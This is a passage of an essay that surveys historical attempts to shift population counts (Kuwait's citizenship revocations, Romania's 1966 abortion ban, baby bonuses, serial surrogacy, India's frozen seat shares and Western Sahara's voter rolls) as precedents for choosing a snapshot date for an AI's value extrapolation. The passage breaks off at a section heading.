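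*Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements* (Stockwood, 2026) describes people losing access to banking, health care, schooling, jobs and pensions when their identity documents stop working. They are expected to recover an old nationality or find a new one within a year, which is practically impossible for someone whose family has been Kuwaiti for generations. Students abroad have lost government scholarships, according to The New Arab's *From citizen to stateless*.

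Middle East Eye reports that Iman, who was born in Kuwait, became a citizen through marriage and later divorced her husband because of domestic abuse. After losing her citizenship, she said publicly that she would recover it through the law. Officials handcuffed and interrogated her, and deported her to Egypt without her children. Another woman, Layla, had given up her Saudi nationality to become Kuwaiti, and the Saudi authorities refused to help her get it back.

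Lebanon took 17 years to make its first withdrawals after the 1994 decree. Kuwait's government could move much faster because it had no parliament to answer to and its courts could not review the decisions.

### Moving people between lists

A government that can remove more than 30,000 women from its list of citizens in two months could probably add as many people just as quickly, and far faster than it could by raising the birth rate.

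But naturalization only changes the citizenship of people who already exist, so it gains nothing under per-person weighting. Under state-block weighting, if each state's weight followed its number of residents, Malaysia would have gained when the immigrants arrived in Sabah, and the cards they obtained there would add nothing. If the weight followed the number of citizens, each card would add one person to Malaysia's count and should remove one from that of the Philippines or Indonesia.

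The other country might not remove that person from its records, especially if Malaysian officials issued the card in secret. An Indonesian plantation worker with a false Malaysian card could then be counted once for each country, which would make the naturalization a form of padding.

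## Romania 1966 and later attempts to raise births

Unlike naturalization, births add people to the world's total, but they take months at least and depend on the decisions of millions of couples. Romania's communist government restricted those decisions in 1966 by banning most abortions without warning. Romanian women had almost twice as many babies the next year.

### Decree 770

Romania made abortion easily available in 1957 but kept modern contraceptives hard to get, so many couples relied on abortion to limit family size. *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*, by Horga, Gerdts and Potts, reports that doctors were performing 1.1 million abortions a year by the mid-1960s, about four for every live birth. This amounted to 3.9 abortions over the average woman's lifetime, the highest figure ever recorded.

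In October 1966, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government issued Decree 770, which made abortion legal only if the woman was over 45, already had at least four children, or had become pregnant through rape or incest, or if the pregnancy was dangerous or the fetus had a congenital defect. The government also restricted modern contraceptives. *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) says the government's main aim was to secure a future labor force.

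The government enforced the decree harshly. According to Country Studies' *Demographic Policy*, police were present in hospitals to prevent illegal abortions. The security police investigated suspected cases, and the women and the medical staff who helped them could go to prison. Women had to undergo gynecological examinations. Married couples who had no child within two years paid extra income tax unless they had medical proof of infertility, and unmarried people paid a "celibate" tax.

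Legal abortions fell from more than a million in 1965 to 52,000 in 1967. Births rose from 273,687 in 1966 to 527,764 in 1967, an increase of 93%. Horga and colleagues give these figures for total fertility, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at the birth rates of the time:

| Period | Children per woman |
|---|---|
| Just before the decree | 1.9 |
| 1967–68 | 3.6 |
| 1970 | 2.9 |
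| 1980–84 | 2.2 |
| 1985–89 | 2.3 |
| 1990, after repeal | 1.8 |
| 1993–94 | 1.4 |

An abortion ban can work faster than an incentive because it affects pregnancies that have already begun. A woman who was two months pregnant in October 1966 and could no longer get an abortion would have given birth around May 1967. A couple who decided that October to have a child to get a payment could not have had one before July.

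From 1967 to 1971, Romania's fertility averaged about 3.21 children per woman, compared with 2.15 in five other countries of the Soviet bloc. If births rose in proportion to fertility, Romania had about 940,000 more births over those five years than it would have had at its old rate of 1.9, and about 760,000 more than at the other countries' rate. That would be 4% to 5% of its population of about 19 million. The lower estimate may be slightly too low, because Bulgaria, one of the five countries, introduced its own abortion restrictions in 1968.

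Some of these parents would have had a child a few years later anyway, which reduced the decree's effect on the long-run population. But that would not matter to a government trying to raise its numbers by a snapshot date. If the date fell in 1970, a child born in 1967 instead of 1972 would count as much as a child whose parents had never wanted another.

### Why the increase faded

By 1970, about 40% of the increase in fertility had already disappeared. Horga and colleagues explain that women gradually found illegal contraceptives or abortions. Country Studies also calls the rise short-lived, and links its end to the police returning to their normal duties. The government could not keep police in every hospital long enough to deter doctors and patients for more than a year or two.

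The government tightened the restrictions again in 1985, as *Reductions in abortion-related mortality following policy reform* describes. Fertility averaged 2.3 for the rest of the decade, barely higher than in the early 1980s, so the new restrictions seem to have added very few births. By then, people had had almost twenty years to learn how to get around the law.

Dumanescu and Bolovan (2022) conclude that by the end of communism, the level and pattern of fertility had nearly returned to what they were before 1966. This slightly overstates the return, since fertility was still about a fifth higher (2.3 compared with 1.9) and dropped to 1.8 in the year after the repeal. The collapse of the regime and its economy may account for part of that drop, but the decree was probably still preventing some abortions until 1989, though far fewer than in 1967.

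A temporary increase in births might be enough for a one-time headcount. A government that knew the snapshot date could impose a ban three years beforehand, get the extra births before people found ways around it, and not care what happened later.

### What the decree cost

Maternal deaths rose from 85 per 100,000 live births in 1965 to 169 in 1989. Unsafe abortions caused 147 of those 169 deaths, while deaths from other obstetric causes kept falling. At that rate, unsafe abortions would kill more than 460 women in a year with 315,000 births, about the number in 1990. Maternal mortality fell by half within a year of the repeal of the abortion ban.

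Many families could not look after the children they had. Köksal and colleagues cite unofficial estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 children were abandoned or placed in institutions while the ban was in force. The orphanages were dirty and badly understaffed, and the children in them had high rates of infectious disease and developmental disability. Children who stayed with their families went to overcrowded schools, and those born just after the ban took effect did worse in education and work than those born just before.

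In a headcount, a child in one of these orphanages would count as much as any other child, so the rule alone would give a government no reason to care whether anyone could raise the children it was adding.

The extra children also might not have shared the government's values. The oldest of them were 22 in December 1989, when Romanians overthrew Ceaușescu. The new government abolished the decree within days.

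Few countries could repeat Romania's jump today, because it depended on Romania having four abortions for every birth. In 2024, Romania had 148,916 births and 29,391 reported abortions. Even if all those pregnancies had ended in births, births would have risen by only about a fifth.

Taking away contraceptives would affect many more people, since a survey that Horga and colleagues cite found that over 70% of Romanians were using some form of contraception. But people could smuggle them or have less sex, and many people had small families before modern contraceptives were common. *Level and Factors Related to Unintended Pregnancy*, an article about Iran's newer policies to raise births, reports that fertility there began to fall in 1985, four years before the government introduced its family planning program, and that family planning accounted for only 61% of the decline. The article cites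 Romania as a warning against restricting family planning.

### Moving births across a date

Democracies that want more births usually offer money instead. On 11 May 2004, Australia's government announced the Baby Bonus, a payment of A$3,000 for every child born on or after 1 July. That date was seven weeks away, too soon for a child conceived after the announcement to be born at full term, so at first the policy could only change when women who were already pregnant gave birth.

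Gans and Leigh (2009) found in *Born on the first of July* that births dipped sharply in the weeks before the bonus began, then reached their highest daily total in thirty years on 1 July. Money Management's *Study finds tax benefits delay births and deaths* reports 490 births on 30 June, 978 on 1 July and 902 on 2 July.

Gans and Leigh estimate that parents moved more than 1,000 births past the deadline, about a quarter of them by more than a week. That was 6% of the births expected in the preceding 28 days, according to Brunner and Kuhn (2014). Most of the change came from rescheduled cesareans and induced labors. When the government raised the bonus on 1 July 2006, parents delayed births again.

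German parents did the same as Australians. *Financial incentives, timing of births, and infant health* (2017) reports that they, especially working mothers, moved about 1,000 births from the last days of 2006 to the first days of 2007 to qualify for a new parental benefit.

With a snapshot date, parents would have a reason to hurry births instead of delaying them, because a baby born the day after would not count. Spain is a closer parallel. In May 2010, its government announced it would stop paying a €2,500 bonus for babies born after 31 December. *The Impact of Scheduling Birth Early on Infant Health* (Borra, González and Sevilla, 2016) found that more than 2,000 families brought a birth forward from January to December, equivalent to more than a fifth of Spain's about 9,000 weekly births.

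A government could pay more than Spain did, or order its hospitals to schedule deliveries early, but doctors can bring a birth forward by only a few weeks without serious danger to the child. Delivering every baby two weeks early would have given Spain a quick, one-time gain of about 18,000 people, or 0.04% of its population.

People can also move deaths across a date, at least in official records. Money Management also describes a study of deaths around a tax deadline, in which the economists conceded that relatives might have hidden bodies until the new financial year. For a government, reporting its supporters' deaths a few days late would be cheaper than keeping them alive with medicine until the snapshot date, as in Hubinger's example.

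### How many extra children money buys

Akyol and Vergili (2026) point out in *Future of Bonus Babies* that the first babies conceived in response to the Australian bonus could not have been born before about February 2005. An increase after that date can't come from rescheduled cesareans, but it could still come from couples who had a child in 2005 instead of 2008.

According to *The impact of the Baby Bonus payment in New South Wales*, birth rates in Australia's most populous state had been falling since 1997 but rose sharply in 2005 and again in 2006. The bonus had no significant effect on first births, but third and later births increased in every age group, social class and area. This early evidence did not show whether these parents were having more children overall or having the same number sooner.

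Counting mothers' children years later can show whether a bonus led to more births or only earlier ones. e61 Institute's *Baby Bonus led to more children, not just earlier births* (2025) reports that mothers exposed to the bonus had 6.8% more children by 2022 and were more likely to have three or more. That increase is close to the 6.5% rise in births during the bonus's first year, which was about 16,250 babies. If the estimates are right, most of the babies conceived because of the bonus were additional.

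The program cost A$799 million a year, or about A$50,000 per extra birth, which is A$86,000 in today's money. This was far more than the A$3,000 payment because, for every extra baby, the government also paid for about 15 who would have been born anyway. Paying only for the extra babies would be far cheaper, but nobody can tell which ones they are.

Births rose by 10% among mothers with no taxable income, while higher-income families showed little or no response. A government that paid everyone the same amount would therefore mainly add children of its poorer citizens, whose values might differ from those of the people running it.

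The effect was small compared with that of Romania's decree. At Australia's 2004 birth rate, a 6.5% increase in births lasting five years would add about 0.4% to the population, roughly a tenth of what Romania achieved. A larger payment would presumably do more, but the same bonus might do less now because, as e61's researchers caution, Australian families already have paid parental leave and more childcare than in 2004. In a separate statement, e61 Institute (2025) said that payments could meaningfully raise fertility in some groups but could not fully counter the wider trends.

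Hungary has tried much harder, with housing grants, subsidized loans and lifelong exemptions from income tax for mothers of large families. Its total fertility rose from about 1.2 in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, but fell below 1.4 in 2024. Fertility followed a similar path in neighboring countries and rose even higher in Czechia. The Hungarian policies therefore probably caused only part of the increase.

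South Korea spent heavily on encouraging births for almost two decades while its fertility kept falling, to 0.72 children per woman in 2023. It rose slightly to 0.75 in 2024, partly because couples were holding weddings they had put off during the pandemic. National trends like these can't show what would have happened without the spending, and South Korea's fertility might have fallen further. They do suggest that government spending alone can't bring fertility back to two children per woman.

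Politicians can also ask people to have more children, as some in southern India have done out of concern for their states' seats in parliament. There is little reason to expect speeches to work better than money.

A government that only wants more people alive on the snapshot date has an easier task than one that wants larger families, because it could pay people to have their planned children earlier. In 2025, a working group for Finland's government suggested exploring a payment for earlier childbearing, to help people have the families they want while they still can. Such a payment would raise the number of people alive on a given date even if nobody ended up with more children.

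### A big family for voting

Surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for someone else, lets a rich person have far more children than any couple could, and at least one man may have wanted so many children partly for their votes.

In 2014, police raided a condominium in Bangkok and found nine babies fathered by Mitsutoki Shigeta, a man in his early twenties and the son of a Japanese telecom billionaire. The South China Morning Post's *How Japanese businessman Mitsutoki Shigeta fathered 16 surrogate babies* reports that the births took place in nine hospitals and that at least five district offices issued the birth certificates. A clerk in any one office would have seen only a few of the children.

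Mariam Kukunashvili, co-founder of an agency that had supplied two of the surrogates, said Shigeta wanted 10 to 15 babies a year for the rest of his life. She said he wanted "a big family for voting" so that he could win an election in Japan.

This account is probably secondhand. *Japanese Father of 13 Thai Surrogate Children Veiled in Mystery* (Khaosod English, 2018), an AP story, reports that Kukunashvili said Shigeta had told her this. But in the Bangkok Post's *Interpol warned of serial surrogacy*, she stressed that she had never met him, and she seems to have relied on her staff. Her agency was also under scrutiny at the time, so she had a reason to make Shigeta's requests look strange.

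In her favor, documents appear to confirm that she wrote to Interpol in August 2013, a year before the raid. But the passages the Bangkok Post quotes from her message are about frozen sperm and the number of babies, not voting. Shigeta's Thai lawyer said his client simply wanted a big family. Thai authorities ruled out trafficking, and in 2018 a court gave Shigeta sole custody of 13 children.

The plan would have been a very slow way to win elections. The children would have needed Japanese citizenship, and they would have had to reach voting age and then vote for their father. Even the 1,000 children that Japanese tabloids said he wanted would have decided only a small local election. If an AI instead extrapolated the values of everyone alive on a fixed date, the children would count without having to reach voting age.

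### Larger orders

Others have since tried to have families of this size. Long, Foldy and Wei (2025) report in *The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate* that clerks at a Los Angeles court noticed Xu Bo's name on several surrogacy petitions. Xu, a Chinese video game billionaire, was seeking parental rights to at least four unborn children and had at least eight more already born or on the way. He told the judge in 2023 that he wanted about 20 children, all boys, to take over his business one day. He had not yet met the children being raised by nannies nearby. The judge refused his request for parental rights.

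Nobody outside Xu's circle seems to know how many children he has. His company said on social media that he had more than 100 through surrogates in the United States. It later said that only 12 of them were born there and denied a former girlfriend's claim that he had 300 (Burleigh 2026, *Chinese billionaire who has fathered more than 100 children*).

The head of a chain of fertility clinics also told Long and colleagues that he had turned away a businessman who wanted more than 200 children at once. An agency owner in California said he had helped with an order for 100 children, which the client had spread over several agencies. Wang Huiwu, an education executive, had 10 daughters, reportedly so that they could marry powerful men.

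In October 2026, police in California arrested Guojun Xuan and Silvia Zhang on child abuse charges. KSL's *California couple arrested on child abuse charges in horrifying surrogacy probe* reports that they had at least 21 children, nearly all born through surrogates and most between one and three years old when police found them. Prosecutors say that nannies beat the children daily while the couple watched on cameras. The couple deny everything and have pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors were still investigating why the couple wanted so many children. The couple's lawyer said that Xuan wanted the children to contribute to society.

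The reported motives in these later cases are inheritance, business and marriage, not votes. The cases show that some people will pay to have dozens of children and leave most of the upbringing to employees. If living people received equal shares of an AI's wealth and parents controlled their children's shares, such people would have another reason to have many children.

Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, used a much cheaper method, sperm donation, which Burleigh reports has led to at least 100 births in 12 countries. But many of the women would probably have used another donor without him, so his donations may have added few people to the world's population. The families raising the children also have no obligation to teach them Durov's values.

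### What limits engineered births

A surrogate pregnancy takes nine months and usually produces one child. A million extra babies by a given date would therefore require almost a million women willing to be pregnant during the same year or so. If some of them delayed having their own children to do it, the gain would be smaller.

Surrogacy would also be expensive. Long and colleagues put the cost at up to $200,000 per child, so a million children could cost $200 billion. Much of that goes to clinics, lawyers and agencies. One surrogate for Xuan and Zhang received base pay of $45,000, around the average, according to The New Yorker's *A wealthy couple obtained dozens of children through surrogates*. The Australian bonus produced extra children for less than half the cost of surrogacy, even if one counts Australian dollars as American ones. A large state would therefore do better to pay its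 own citizens to have children. Surrogacy makes more sense for a very rich person or a small, very rich movement.

Many countries ban or heavily restrict commercial surrogacy, including India, China and most of Western Europe. Thailand banned it for foreign clients after the Shigeta case, and much of the business moved to Cambodia until Cambodia passed its own law. The United States has no federal law on surrogacy, and only New York requires agencies to have a special license. Nearly a third of the babies born to American surrogates between 2014 and 2020 were for parents from abroad, and more than 40% of those were for parents from China (Marsden 2026, *The Chinese trend of buying babies abroad*). In November 2025, Senator Rick Scott introduced a bill to stop people from China and some other countries from using American surrogates.

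Under state-block weighting, these children might not count for their parents' country. Babies born in the United States have normally been American citizens under the 14th Amendment. If each state's weight depended on its number of citizens, a Chinese couple who took their American-born child home to China would have added one person to the American total.

An artificial womb could in principle remove the need for surrogates, but most existing research aims to save very premature babies. In 2017, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks, but the lambs had already spent most of a normal pregnancy inside their mothers. In 2021, scientists at Israel's Weizmann Institute grew mouse embryos outside the womb from about day 5 to day 11 of a roughly 20-day pregnancy. Nobody is known to have brought a human from conception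 to birth this way. Even if someone did, the child would probably take about nine months to develop and then need years of care, which Romania's government failed to provide for many of the children born because of its decree.

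## India: seats frozen at the 1971 census

In 1976, while India's government was pressing people to have fewer children, it fixed each state's share of seats in parliament according to the 1971 census, so that states would not lose influence as their birth rates fell. Later governments have kept those shares for half a century. This is the closest real precedent for choosing a counting date so that later population growth brings no extra power.

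### Why India stopped updating the shares

India's constitution requires each state's share of seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, to be proportional to its population. Constituencies within a state should also have roughly equal populations. Officials are supposed to readjust both after every census, a process called delimitation. Commissions did this after the censuses of 1951, 1961 and 1971, while the house grew from 494 seats to 543 (Patel 2026, *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*).

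Under this rule, a growing state could lose seats if the rest of the country grew faster. Tamil Nadu, in the far south, went from 41 seats to 39 in the 1960s. But the national government was asking every state to promote family planning, and a state that did it well could expect to lose seats.

The 42nd Amendment to the constitution froze each state's share of seats at its 1971 level until after the 2001 census. The freeze came during the Emergency, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had jailed opponents and suspended civil liberties. Her government sterilized about 8 million people in the year to March 1977, many of them under pressure.

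This made 1971 a retroactive cutoff. States already expected the 1971 census to affect their seats for the next ten years, so they had some reason to exaggerate their populations. But nobody could have known that the figures would be used for fifty years, and by 1976 it was too late to inflate the count.

In the 1,000-person example, frozen shares would leave the group of 100 with 10% whether it gained 50 members or lost 50. India's government was concerned about the group that loses members. There is little sign that any state had been trying to raise births to win seats, so the freeze has never been tested against a government determined to do so.

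The next government repealed much of the 42nd Amendment but kept the freeze. In 2001, the 84th Amendment extended it until the first census taken after 2026 is published. Surya and Sriram (2026) report in *Issues for Consideration* that the official purpose was to motivate state governments to stabilize their populations.

It is hard to tell whether the freeze worked. Fertility fell almost everywhere in India, but the freeze covered every state, so there is no state outside it to compare them with. Fertility in Kerala, another southern state, was already falling before 1976. Parents presumably weren't thinking about parliamentary seats when they decided how many children to have, so the freeze could have affected births only through what state governments did.

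### Growth still paid inside a state

The freeze fixed the number of seats each state had. An amendment in 2003 let officials redraw boundaries within each state using the 2001 census, so a fast-growing district could still gain seats from a slow-growing one.

In 2001, census enumerators counted 1.99 million people in Nagaland, a small northeastern state, 65% more than in 1991. In 2011, they counted 1.98 million. Populations don't normally grow that much in a decade and then stop, and Nagaland's own government rejected the 2001 figure as inflated.

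Nagaland has only one seat in the Lok Sabha, so its people had nothing to gain there. Tribes and districts were competing for seats in the state assembly and for development money.

### What an update would change

Brown Political Review, a student publication, reports that each member of parliament represents 1.75 million people in Kerala and 3.35 million in Bihar, a poor state in the north. Kerala has 20 seats and Bihar has 40, so these figures imply populations of about 35 million and 134 million.

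India has a little over 1.4 billion people and 543 seats, or about 2.6 million people per seat. At that ratio, Kerala would have about 13 seats, 7 fewer than now, and Bihar would have about 51, 11 more. *India's Fiscal Federalism Must Be Reimagined*, an interview reposted by Sangam, says that most projections also have Kerala losing 7 seats, but Bihar gaining only 9. The projected changes depend on the population estimates and on how many seats small states keep.

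The table below combines those projections with Surya and Sriram's calculations from the 2011 census. All the figures are for a house that stays at about its current size.

| State | People per seat in 2011 | Seats now | Seats by 2011 population | Seats by 2026 population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu | 1.85 million | 39 | 32 | 29 |
| Kerala | 1.67 million | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 2.50 million | 80 | 89 | 92 |
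| Bihar | 2.60 million | 40 | 46 | 49 |

A vote in Kerala now has almost twice the weight of a vote in Bihar, up from about 1.6 times in 2011. Most of this gap arose because Bihar's population has grown by roughly 215% since 1971 and Kerala's by roughly 70%. If the two states had started with equal numbers of people per seat, that difference in growth alone would make a vote in Kerala worth 1.85 times as much as one in Bihar.

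### Sixteen children

As the end of the freeze approached, some southern politicians began asking for larger families. On 21 October 2024, M. K. Stalin, then chief minister of Tamil Nadu, spoke at a mass wedding in Chennai. A traditional Tamil blessing wishes a couple sixteen kinds of wealth. Stalin said that with the state at risk of losing parliamentary seats, people might wonder why they shouldn't have sixteen children instead. At another wedding, in March 2025, he said he used to tell newlyweds to take their time but now had to ask them to have children immediately.

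N. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of neighboring Andhra Pradesh, had made a similar appeal a few days before the Chennai wedding. He said his government was considering a law that would let people stand in local elections only if they had more than two children. The state assembly made a much milder change that November, repealing a 1990s rule that had barred people with more than two children from standing.

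In March 2025, one of Naidu's party colleagues, Andhra Pradesh member of parliament Kalisetti Appala Naidu, went further. He offered women who had a third child 50,000 rupees if it was a girl or a cow if it was a boy.

Stalin's appeals are the clearest case of a politician linking births to a coming headcount, though they were partly a joke and a memorable way to complain about the seat rules. Chandrababu Naidu talked mainly about aging and villages with few young people left. Those are serious concerns in a state with low fertility, so he could have wanted more births even if the freeze had been permanent.

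### Too few births to save a seat

There is no good evidence that the appeals have raised births. A child conceived just after the first speeches would have been born around July 2025, and India usually publishes its fertility estimates a year or two late. A Mint column copied by Magzter puts fertility well below 2.1 children per woman in every southern state, compared with 3 in Bihar and 2.4 in Uttar Pradesh, but the appeals are too recent for those figures to show their effect.

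Even a strong response would have had little effect on Tamil Nadu's seat count. The next census will count people as of 1 March 2027, leaving less than 20 months for babies conceived after the speeches to be born. Tamil Nadu has roughly 900,000 births a year, or about 1.45 million in that time. If births had risen by 6.5%, as they did in the first year of Australia's Baby Bonus, the state would have had about 94,000 extra people, less than 4% of the number needed for one seat.

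If Tamil Nadu had instead matched Romania's 93% increase, it would have gained about 1.35 million people, or roughly half a seat, when it stood to lose ten. To protect its seats through births, a state government would have had to start decades earlier, when the national government was urging it to reduce them.

### How a late census brought the deadline forward

India normally holds a census every ten years, in years ending in 1. When parliament extended the freeze in 2001, the first census after 2026 was due in 2031. But the government postponed the 2021 census during the pandemic and then kept putting it off.

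Officials finally scheduled the house listing for April to September 2026 and the population count for February 2027. For most of the country, the reference moment is midnight at the start of 1 March 2027, much like the UTC timestamp that Martin Randall suggested for CEV.

Because the delayed census falls after 2026, its publication would end the freeze about four years earlier than people expected in 2001. A census held a year sooner would not have ended it. Officials don't seem to have chosen 2027 to end the freeze sooner, but people who schedule a census could choose a date with that aim. Negotiators who tied an AI's snapshot date to a future event would have to watch whoever controlled its timing.

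### The April bill

The government had another reason to act before the 2027 figures came out. In 2023, parliament had agreed to reserve a third of its seats for women, but only after a delimitation based on the next census. Surya and Sriram thought it unlikely that officials could finish that delimitation before the 2029 election.

In April 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government introduced a set of bills to deal with both issues. They would have raised the maximum size of the Lok Sabha from 550 to 850 and divided the seats by population again, using the 2011 census, which was still the latest one published. Because this was another retroactive date, Tamil Nadu could not have improved its position by having more babies.

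Most states would have gained seats because the house was growing, but their shares would have changed. Surya and Sriram calculate that if the number of seats rose by half, Tamil Nadu would go from 39 seats to 48, but its share of the house would fall from 7.2% to 5.9%. Uttar Pradesh would go from 80 seats to 133, and its share would rise from 14.7% to 16.4%.

The bills would also have let parliament decide by ordinary law when to redraw seats and which census to use. Surya and Sriram warned that a government with a simple majority could then make both choices. Choosing among censuses can favor one side as much as adding people can, and it requires no falsified forms. Southern states, for example, would prefer the 1971 census to the 2011 one, and the 2011 census to the 2027 one.

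A constitutional amendment requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting and a majority of the whole house. On 17 April, the date given in Hindustan Times' *Law & politics* (2026), the government received 298 votes to 230, short of the 352 it needed. Fathima, Chandrashekar and Raju, in *Delimitation Bills clear Lok Sabha hurdle, head to Rajya Sabha*, describe the southern states' objection that the plan would penalize them for lowering their fertility. In *Delimitation After Defeat*, written a month after the vote, Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina (2026) considered the battle over representation delayed rather than resolved.

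### The December bill

The government tried again on 30 November with a compromise that would give every state 50% more seats and keep each state's existing share until 2051. *Delimitation* (Wankhade, 2026) gives the new limits as 815 seats for the states and 35 for the territories that the national government administers.

The revised bill won over some parties that had opposed the first one. Hindustan Times' *Southern shift puts NDA closer to ‘magic number’ required for delimitation bill* (2026) reported that southern parties had changed position, bringing the government close to the two-thirds majority the bill required. These parties included Stalin's party, the DMK, whose support Nair (2026) notes in *Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill passed with 363 votes*.

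On 1 December, the Lok Sabha approved the bill with 363 votes, ten more than it needed, to 166 against. The upper house approved it on 3 December by 177 to 65, as Bakshi (2026) reports in *Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill On Delimitation Crosses Rajya Sabha By 177-65*. At least half of the state legislatures still have to approve the larger house. The Express Tribune's *India's parliament approves landmark bills to expand legislatures, redraw electoral map* (2026) calls this a formality because Modi's alliance has enough votes.

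The government said that each member of a larger house would represent fewer people, and presented the reform above all as a victory for women. The main opposition party, Congress, supported the quota for women but said the government was using it as an excuse to redraw boundaries in its own favor. According to ABC News' *India’s lower house passes landmark legislation to expand Parliament* (2026), Home Minister Amit Shah promised a fair process. A Congress leader alleged that the government had used money and threats to get its majority. Modi's party denied a separate allegation that it had stopped a Congress member from traveling to the vote.

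The dispute over boundaries will probably continue, because the government appoints the head of the commission that draws them and nobody can challenge the commission's final orders in court. Wankhade reports that critics say recent redrawing in Assam and in Jammu and Kashmir weakened Muslim voters' influence. Fixing each state's share of seats does not prevent disputes within the state, just as guaranteeing seats for Christians in Lebanon did not settle who elected the Christian members.

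### Who gained from the freeze

The December bill did far more for Tamil Nadu than wedding speeches could have. With 50% more seats, the state will have about 58, ten more than the 48 it would have received from the 2011 census. Its politicians secured that share by finding enough votes in parliament. To earn it through population, the state would have needed about 16 million more people in 2011, on top of the 72 million it had.

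The freeze protected states that had promoted family planning, as the national government asked. Without the freeze, Tamil Nadu and Kerala would have lost seats because their families were smaller, and their leaders might well have concluded that promoting family planning had been a mistake. That is a good reason to compensate them, but it is less clear why the compensation should last until 2051.

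The freeze gives less weight to voters in states whose populations have grown faster. A voter in Bihar has about 78% of the weight of an average Indian voter, while one in Kerala has almost 150%. Many of the voters with less weight are poor, and most were born after 1976, so they had no say in the freeze or the family size that led to it. Hindustan Times' *A bigger Lok Sabha, a wider imbalance* (2026) argues that the new law takes India further from giving every vote equal value. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) warns that the north may remain underrepresented.

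The government says a uniform increase will not change states' relative representation, as Nair (2026) explains in *Delimitation explained*. That is true of each state's share of seats, but if Bihar keeps growing faster than Kerala, each Bihari's vote will keep losing weight compared with each Keralan's. The gap may widen more slowly than before, because fertility has fallen in the north too.

Some southern leaders defend the imbalance on other grounds. Mohan (2026), in *Landmark delimitation Bills pass after pitched debates, reshaping India's electoral map*, cites the political scientist Milan Vaishnav's point that equal votes would not satisfy states that want their influence to reflect what they contribute to the federation. Southern states pay a large part of India's taxes. But this argument is for giving richer states more weight, and it would apply even if every state's population had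 grown at the same rate.

India has handled tax revenue differently. In 2020, the commission that recommends how states should share it switched from 1971 populations to those of 2011, and gave 12.5% of the weight in its formula to success in lowering fertility. This updated the headcount while giving the southern states some compensation. India could correct parliamentary seats in a similar way, but a state would then have a reason to reduce its births even if they were already very low.

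Frozen shares can also make it worthwhile to move voters. A Bihari worker who moves to Kerala and registers there nearly doubles the weight of their vote. In theory, a party could gain by moving spare supporters from an underweighted state to an overweighted one. This would be expensive, and there is no sign that Indian parties do it on a large scale. If countries had frozen weights, naturalizing people on paper would be cheaper than moving them.

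### What an expiry date does to the incentive

The freeze postpones the reward for births but doesn't remove it. A child born in Uttar Pradesh in 1980 added nothing to the state's seats then, but would probably still be alive in 2001, when the freeze was first due to end, and in 2027, when it was next due to end. A patient state government could have encouraged births throughout the freeze, knowing that the children would count later.

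Elected politicians rarely plan decades ahead, and a chief minister who faces an election every five years has little reason to pay for births that might bring the state another seat in 25 years. The appeals for larger families came in 2024, when the end of the freeze was close enough for politicians to worry about it. A ruling party or monarch expecting to stay in power for decades might start encouraging births much sooner.

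The delay matters even more for padding and naturalization, because governments can use those methods in the last months before a count. A freeze gives them no reason to start early, but it doesn't discourage them from cheating when it is about to end.

Repeated extensions may weaken the incentive further. India's politicians have put off the update twice, in 2001 and 2026, and a state planning for 2051 has to consider that they may do so again. With each extension, more seats would have to move at the next update, and the states that would lose them have more reason to resist. But a state government could also conclude that the terms are always negotiable and that a larger population would strengthen its case next time.

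A single count for an AI would differ from India's freeze if its result were final. Once the AI had used the 1971 shares, or any others, governments would have no later census to prepare for. If the agreement instead promised a review after 25 years, governments would have a reason to increase their populations, because people born in the meantime could count at the review.

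## Western Sahara and New Caledonia: electorates tied to a past date

India's frozen seats limit the weight of each state, but everyone who moves to a state can still vote there. Negotiators in Western Sahara and New Caledonia used a past date to determine which individuals could vote, so that people who settled later could not decide whether the territory became independent. Western Sahara's referendum was never held, while New Caledonia has held three. An attempt to let later arrivals vote in New Caledonia's local elections set off deadly riots in 2024.

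### A list from before the settlers

Western Sahara lies on the Atlantic coast south of Morocco and was a Spanish colony until the 1970s. In 1974, while preparing for a referendum there, Spain took a census that listed about 74,000 Sahrawis, the territory's traditionally nomadic people. King Hassan II of Morocco said he could not accept a vote that offered independence. In November 1975, he sent 350,000 unarmed civilians across the border to press Morocco's claim to the territory. Spain withdrew, Morocco occupied most of Western Sahara, and more than 100,000 Sahrawis fled to camps around Tindouf, in Algeria.

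The Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, fought Morocco until a ceasefire in 1991. By then, both sides had accepted in principle a United Nations plan for Sahrawis to choose between independence and joining Morocco. The UN created a mission, MINURSO, to organize the vote, which it scheduled for January 1992.

The plan started from the 1974 census because it was the last count before Moroccans began to settle in the territory. Neither side could add names to that census, but people could still claim that it had missed them, so it was worthwhile to bring in more claimants. Human Rights Watch's *Keeping it Secret* reports that in 1991 Morocco moved 40,000 people into the territory, saying they were Sahrawis. They lived in guarded tent cities and received food from the Moroccan government. The plan allowed Sahrawis living elsewhere to return only after the UN had accepted them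 as voters.

### People the census had missed

The Spanish census was bound to miss some Sahrawis, because nomadic families crossed the colony's borders with their herds and had relatives on the other side. The United Nations' *Rapport du Secrétaire général sur la situation concernant le Sahara occidental* (2001) says that Polisario wanted only the 74,000 people counted in that census to vote. Morocco wanted to add thousands more, including Sahrawis who had fled to Morocco under Spanish rule and people from areas that Spain had handed to Morocco in the 1950s and 1960s.

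In December 1991, the UN Secretary-General added four criteria for who could vote. According to a Moroccan envoy's description, reported by the Moroccan news site Yabiladi, people could qualify if they were in the territory in 1974 but missed by the census, if they were close relatives of eligible people, if they were the children of Sahrawis born there, or if they had lived there for six years in a row, or twelve in total, before 1974.

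None of this would help an ordinary Moroccan who had moved to the territory in 1980, but someone who had never left Casablanca might qualify by showing that their father was born there. Polisario objected that two of the criteria would let in people who were not Sahrawis. The two sides were now arguing less about the date than about how anyone could prove a family's connection to the territory before it.

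### How the UN identified voters

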